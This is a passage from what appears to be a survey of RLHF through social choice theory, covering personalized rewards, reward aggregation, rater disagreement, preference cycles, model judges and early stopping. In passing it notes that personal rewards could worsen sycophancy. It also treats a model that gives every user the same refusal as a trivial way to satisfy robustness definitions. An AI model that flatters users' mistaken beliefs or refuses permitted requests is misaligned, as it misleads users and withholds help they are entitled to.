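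A model that gives every user the same polite refusal meets all three definitions. A survey of 38,000 people can estimate its average value, it needs almost no computation, and no prompt or poisoned label changes what it does. It is robust as long as people value the refusal above V_min, and the definitions set no minimum for V_min. The trilemma must also require the model to be useful.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that their argument for the theorem consists of sketches, although they claim a proof in the abstract. One sketch multiplies the number of people by the number of disturbances, which gives the number of operations needed to check every combination. A lower bound would have to show that no method works with fewer operations, and sampling uses fewer. Their formula for the required number of operations also has the population size in the denominator, so the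 requirement would fall as the population grew. They don't measure where current systems stand. Their advice to state and justify which compromise a system makes is sensible without the theorem.

### A reward for each person

If pooling causes the loss, developers can stop pooling. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give person i the reward

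r_i(y) = θ_i · ψ(y),

where ψ(y) is a short list of features learned from everyone's comparisons and θ_i contains that person's weights. If a text encoder produces 768 numbers for an answer and ψ reduces them to ten, each person's own labels have to determine only ten weights. The method assumes that every person's true reward has this form and that people's weights differ in every direction, since otherwise the pooled labels would leave some features undetermined. With very few labels per person, Park and colleagues fit one reward to each cluster of similar people instead. This reduces noise but ignores differences within the cluster.

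Separate rewards remove several of the limits described so far. In the detail-and-warmth example, a reward fitted to either group's own choices ranks the warmer near-copy F′ above F, as all five raters do. Separate rewards also remove cycles that come from pooling different people's choices. The formula still does not fit a person whose own choices are cyclic or who finds some answers harder to judge than others.

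Accounting for differences between raters requires information about them, because developers cannot sort anonymous labels by person. As a more practical alternative to the direct methods described earlier, Shirali and colleagues recommend fitting a reward to each type of rater, averaging the rewards, relabelling the dataset with the average, and then running DPO. This uses all the labels, but developers have to know each rater's type and train and store a model for each type.

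### Adding the rewards up

A single chatbot for everyone still requires some way to combine the separate rewards. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, from August 2026, describes each possible model by its effects on people instead of by its parameters. It assumes that each person values an option as a weighted sum of shared features and that the model repeatedly chooses between two options. The model's impact is a list of how much more of each feature its choices deliver than coin tosses would. A person's gain is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature. Gains are therefore linear in the impact, and the possible impacts form a convex set, so finding the best one is a standard optimisation problem.

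The detail-and-warmth example has five raters, three with weights (1, 1) and two with weights (−1, 0). If the options differ by one unit of detail in half the choices and by one unit of warmth in the other half, each impact number can be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.25.

| Aim | Impact on detail, warmth | Gain for each of the three | Gain for each of the two | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
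| Highest average, nobody worse off than with coin tosses | 0, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 |

Protecting the two raters reduces the average gain by a quarter. The corresponding model always picks the warmer option and chooses the level of detail at random. The paper proves that exactly one linear model of this kind produces each impact inside the possible set, so developers can choose the outcome first and then find the model.

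The method shows the trade-off clearly, but someone still has to choose between the rows, and the numbers depend on a common scale. Suppose the two raters have weights of (−2, 0) instead, because they choose more consistently. Giving less detail then has the highest average, and the result for the other three falls from 0.50 to 0. Any method that averages Bradley–Terry rewards gives more weight to people who choose more consistently, whether or not they care more.

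Rules that ignore strength of preference avoid this and also remove the incentive to exaggerate. One such rule decides each choice by a vote, but it loses the information about strength of preference that the average was meant to use.

### Giving users different answers

Developers can avoid combining rewards when different users can receive different answers. Brodkey and colleagues do this for groups of users. Training a separate model for each group fails when groups overlap, because a user who is both under 30 and a parent can receive only one answer. Training one for every combination of K groups could require 2^K models. Their method instead keeps one set of answer probabilities per group, answers each user from a weighted mix of the sets for that user's groups, and updates them all from the user's single comparison. The best distortion guarantee holds for every listed group at once,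 and it approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows.

This lowered the worst-off group's distortion from 1.28 to 1.08 in the coffee study and from 1.36 to 1.07 in the study of sky explanations. The guarantee requires much more data than the experiments suggest. With four answers, six groups and a million comparisons for a single prompt, it still allows a rival to win 57% of the time among a group that makes up a tenth of users. It also covers only the groups that developers list in advance, and the old worst case still applies when group membership reveals nothing about preferences.

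Gârbacea goes further and argues that models should adapt to individuals. Small sets of extra parameters for each user make this practical, and one system serves thousands of these sets on a single graphics processor. On a benchmark of personalised tasks, adapted models did 15–30% better than unadapted ones. Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, since minority users gain and nobody else loses. That holds only if users care solely about their own answers. When they also care about the answers others get, Sen's theorem shows that letting each user decide their own can conflict with Pareto efficiency.

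Personal rewards could also worsen the sycophancy described earlier, because no other rater's choices offset a user's mistaken belief. Gârbacea lists filter bubbles, manipulation and loss of privacy as further risks. But shared models can narrow opinion too, since Gârbacea also cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

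The proposed answer is to personalise within limits. Tone, length and technical level would vary freely, value-laden topics would need safeguards, and factual accuracy and protection from harm would stay the same for everyone. But users disagree about where to set the limits. Suppose 60% want a chatbot to discuss doses of a legal drug and 40% think this endangers others. Any limit on such answers would apply to all of them, and Arrow's theorem applies again once there are three or more possible limits to rank.

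## Do current training pipelines meet the premises of these theorems?

Different theorems assume, for example, that raters compare every pair of answers, that each rater has a settled preference, or that optimisation reaches its exact maximum. Public datasets and recent experiments show how far some of these assumptions hold, although developers' private data may differ.

### How many answers, and how many raters?

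For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected rankings of four to nine answers, which give a comparison for every pair, as the Borda proof requires. Newer public datasets have other formats. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare Community Alignment, which they collected at Meta, with Anthropic's HH-RLHF and with PRISM, for which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored model answers.

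| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Median comparisons per rater | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Labels identify the rater | no | yes | yes |

HH-RLHF and PRISM meet the premise of the single-label theorem by Xiao, Shi and colleagues because each pair of answers has at most one label. With one rater per prompt, different raters' labels conflict only where the reward model scores similar prompts similarly.

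Community Alignment asks each rater to pick one favourite from four answers. Suppose a developer records each pick as three wins, one over each rejected answer. If n_a raters pick answer a and n_b pick answer b, then a beats b in n_a comparisons and loses in n_b. Setting r(a) = log n_a reproduces these odds exactly for every pair, so the fitted reward ranks the answers to that prompt by their number of first choices, as plurality voting does, rather than by Borda count.

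In the five-rater example, A has three first choices and B has two, so the fit ranks A first, whereas full rankings put B first. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the trained model outputs A 60% of the time, B 40% and C never. Picks from one list also cannot form a cycle, whatever the raters' preferences, because raters don't report how they rank the answers they rejected. A perfect Bradley–Terry fit to these picks is therefore no evidence that the raters' preferences follow the formula.

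In plurality voting, similar answers split the votes of the people who like them, a weakness that Xu and colleagues also found in lists. Zhang, Milli and colleagues reduce this risk by prompting one model to write several answers that represent diverse values, instead of sampling each answer independently.

Researchers who surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India prompted language models for diverse answers because independent samples are too alike. Survey participants chose between answers that expressed different values, and their choices varied widely. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers fell within the range of values that only 41% of participants preferred. Among sets of four independently sampled answers, 15% included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included at least one that expressed survival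 values, which emphasise economic and physical security. Prompting for diverse answers raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

Fine-tuning depends on variety among the sampled answers. GPT-4o labelled comparisons by how well each answer expressed a chosen value, and researchers trained models on those labels. The fine-tuned models beat the original model close to half the time when training used independent samples, and roughly 70–90% of the time when it used diverse ones. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so the result shows only that models can learn values as GPT-4o recognises them. If raters never see the answer a group prefers, the votes can't reflect that preference, however they are combined.

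### How much do raters agree?

On matters of taste, agreement can be much lower than the 72.6% among OpenAI's contractors. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch et al., 2026) had professional designers compare four AI-generated graphic designs for each prompt, on criteria such as typography and colour. Five designers judged each prompt. They split 3–2 on 47% of pairs and 4–1 on 36%, and were unanimous on 17%, so two randomly chosen designers agreed about 58% of the time.

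Zhu and colleagues report an average majority of 74.1% among the designers, compared with 62.5% for people tossing coins. The coin-toss figure is wrong. Five people tossing coins would split 3–2 on 62.5% of pairs and be unanimous on about 6%, which gives an average majority of 68.75%. The difference is therefore less than half as large as they report, so the designers share some preferences, but only weakly.

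Forced choices also hide how many raters have no preference. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, compare answers from two anonymous models and can decline to choose either. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that voters called a tie in 18.7% of votes and rated both answers bad in another 17.0%. If a developer counts both kinds of vote as half a win for each side, two excellent answers look the same as two terrible ones.

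In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, participants could accept several answers to a prompt. When the researchers kept only one winner for each of the 107 prompts, the answers in position A won 57, those in B won 36, and those in C won 14. Yet B had the most acceptances overall, 220, against 212 for A and 193 for C. The researchers attribute A's apparent dominance to single-winner selection, but it may come from how they broke ties. If every answer had the same 65% chance of acceptance and ties went to the first answer listed, A, B and C would win about 56, 31 and 19 prompts. The participants' written reasons, some of which reflect local customs or history, are better evidence that the discarded answers represent real points of view.

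### Do labels record stable preferences?

The voting theorems take each person's preferences as given. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often answer without having a view, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They compared ratings that the same person gave to nearly identical material on a 100-point scale, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are.

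Some cases are extreme. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The 36% figure probably overstates the problem. It covers only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. On the other three pairs, whose prompts had the same meaning, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. The researchers also sorted 44 cases in which PRISM raters scored an identical exchange very differently. They attributed 57% to the lack of any real preference and 32% to preferences formed on the spot. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the percentages don't estimate how many labels in the whole dataset lack a preference.

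In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the abstract presents them as the effect of removing inconsistent raters. If both halves rated equally often, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

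Filtering changes almost one verdict in five, which is still a large effect, but the filtered verdicts may not be better. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters may look reliable partly because of the scale. Filtering also removes the more permissive raters, so it is a choice about whose judgement counts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model, and expect judgements about clear differences in quality to be stable.

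Random labels do limited damage to the theorems' conclusions. If a share q of all labels are coin tosses, every win share p becomes (1 − q)p + q/2. This preserves every majority and the Borda order but narrows the gaps between win shares. With q = 20%, for example, a unanimous preference appears as a 90% win share, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a reward gap of 2.2.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that the fitted order can change if raters are more careless about some pairs than others. Suppose raters value A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0. They compare B with C closely, but give a fifth as much attention to A against B and a tenth as much to A against C. They choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% and B over C 73%. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but B's win shares add up to 1.18 and A's to 1.10, so the fit ranks B first. A nearly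 even vote can therefore mean that two answers are equally good or that raters missed a large difference. Halving raters' attention quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better.

Response times could supply some of the missing information. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Participants took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, whereas a single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference. Sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold between participants. Comparing essays is a different task, but it could also take longer when the essays are hard to tell apart.

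### How often do majorities form cycles?

Liu and colleagues proved that if raters rank answers at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Zhu and colleagues measured how often cycles occur with five raters and four items, both in their own data and in random groups of the same size drawn from other datasets.

| What people ranked | Groups of four with a cycle |
|---|---|
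| Random rankings, for comparison | 21.1% |
| Films | 14.6% |
| Types of sushi | 10.7% |
| AI-generated graphic designs, by criterion | 6.2–15.0% |
| AI-generated images, general quality | 6.0% |

Real preferences contained cycles, but fewer than random rankings would contain. None of these datasets consists of written answers, so the rate of cycles in chatbot training could differ. Small panels also produce some cycles by chance.

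Zhu and colleagues found no cycles in any individual designer's choices across 3,600 sets of comparisons. Random choices would produce a cycle in 62.5% of sets. However, the designers kept choosing until their rankings settled, so the procedure may have removed contradictions.

The low cycle rates do not rule out opposing factions among the designers, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that they do. If two blocs hold exactly opposite rankings, the majority preferences match the larger bloc's ranking, so no cycle appears and the smaller bloc loses on every pair. A group without cycles can therefore still contain the kind of minority that single-reward training serves badly.

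The survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues gives some evidence that chatbot users don't fall into separate camps. In each country, people's preferences clustered around balanced answers, with many people on either side. But each person's score averaged a small number of choices, so random choices would also have produced scores spread around the middle.

The effect of a cycle depends on its margins, which Zhu and colleagues do not report. When the fitted scores miss the true log-odds of a nearly even comparison by δ, the expected loss rises by about δ²/8 nats. In a cycle of 3–2 majorities, δ is 0.41, so the increase is 0.02 nats per comparison, or about 3% of the lowest possible loss. Xing tested a similar rule on 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 models, and it predicted the misfit to within about 10%. The votes had a larger cyclic component than sampling noise would explain (p = 0.008),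 but the misfit was small.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analyses 1.8 million Arena votes and finds a similar pattern for near-copies. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores predict, and votes between different models from the same company were 1.12 times as decisive. If the 1.37 factor applies to the log-odds, a predicted 60–40 split becomes about 64–36. A correction with four to six parameters predicted new votes better but hardly changed the leaderboard. Both Arena analyses pool many prompts to compare models, so they do not measure how well a single score fits the answers to one prompt.

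Model judges also make cyclic choices. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three models from 2024 or 2025 compare long answers to questions. GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7% of test cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%. The test seems to include only cases where A beat B and B beat C, so a judge choosing at random would produce a cycle in half of them. According to the review of earlier work in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), cycles are common among model judges and more frequent in weaker ones.

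Cycles in a judge's choices have at least two possible explanations. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are widespread when the options are nearly equal, in which case they do little harm. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes cycles to several competing orderings within one model, each consistent. A judge that switches between orderings creates hidden context, just as a group of different raters does.

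### When principles or model judges replace raters

Hollender and Kraiczy trace training on principles to Anthropic, whose raters judged answers by their helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Anthropic later developed Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides the comparisons. Arrow's theorem applies to three principles as it does to three people, but its conditions are less compelling for principles. A developer could always choose the less harmful answer and use helpfulness only to break ties. This makes harmlessness a dictator in Arrow's sense, which the developer might well want. Developers can also grade answers on each principle and set the weights themselves, without comparing how strongly different people feel.

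A fitted linear reward can contradict a ranking that all the principles agree on, just as it can contradict one that all raters agree on. Hollender and Kraiczy note that two principles with unequal weights are enough for this to happen.

Preferences based on several principles can also form cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built such cycles from answers rated separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, changing the deciding quality from one pair to the next. This produced between 216 and 363 cases for each of four test sets, but it does not show how often cycles would arise in training.

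*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats six measures of language models, including accuracy, running time and output length, as voters. It finds at least one cycle among the models in 51 of the 57 subjects of a knowledge test. It searched every set of three measures and counted a subject if any set produced a cycle, so the result does not show that most comparisons are cyclic. Combining several such measures into one weighted score removes the cycles, but which model ranks first then depends on the weights.

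If annotators judge responses by a principle that is missing from the reward model's input, that principle becomes hidden context, as happens when helpfulness and harmlessness labels are mixed. Adding the principle to the input removes this problem, but developers must still decide how to combine the scores for different principles.

Model judges can also introduce systematic errors. Jahan and colleagues found that when GPT-4o disagreed with a human choice, it preferred the longer answer in 248 of 419 cases. Xing shows that a constant bias of this kind is hard to detect because the Bradley–Terry formula can still fit the judge's choices perfectly. If a judge gives every long answer the same bonus, that bonus becomes part of the reward. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.5 multiplies the odds of a long answer over a short one by about 150.

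Replacing human raters with a model doesn't make users agree with one another, so a single fine-tuned model can still serve some groups much worse than others. The distortion guarantees also assume that the comparisons come from the users themselves, so a model trained on another model's judgements can do worse than the guaranteed bound.

When a program can check a task's output, there are no comparisons to combine, so only the theorems about optimisation and reward errors apply. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the view that such tasks will make human feedback less important, but they think preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

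Personalised rewards may be least accurate for people who often disagree with others, who need them most. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individual people's ratings of texts, using 46 English datasets. Predictions were worse for people who often disagreed with other raters, but not significantly worse for people who had rated fewer texts. Noise could explain part of the gap for people who often disagreed, since someone who answers at random also disagrees with others and is impossible to predict.

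### How close does training come to the optimum?

Developers stop training after a limited number of steps, usually before reaching the exact maximum of the objective. In an idealised procedure, each step multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and also pulls the model slightly back towards the reference model. The log-odds between any two answers then move steadily from their reference values to their optimal ones, so stopping partway gives the same model as finishing with a larger β.

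In the drinks example, 70% of raters prefer coffee. With an even reference model and β = 0.1, the optimal model suggests tea only 0.02% of the time. If training stops halfway to the optimum, measured in log-odds, the model suggests tea 1.4% of the time. If it stops a tenth of the way, the model suggests tea 30% of the time. Early stopping also limits the effect of reward errors. In the earlier example, it would reduce the share of the overrated odd answer from 69% at the optimum to 1.5% at the halfway point. Results that assume the optimum may therefore overstate both preference collapse and the effect of reward errors in short training runs.

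Real training does not follow this path exactly, and departing from the optimum can also reduce variety, as it did in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2. Developers who have the reward model, the fine-tuned model and the reference model can measure the departure directly, because at the optimum r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) has the same value for every answer to a prompt.
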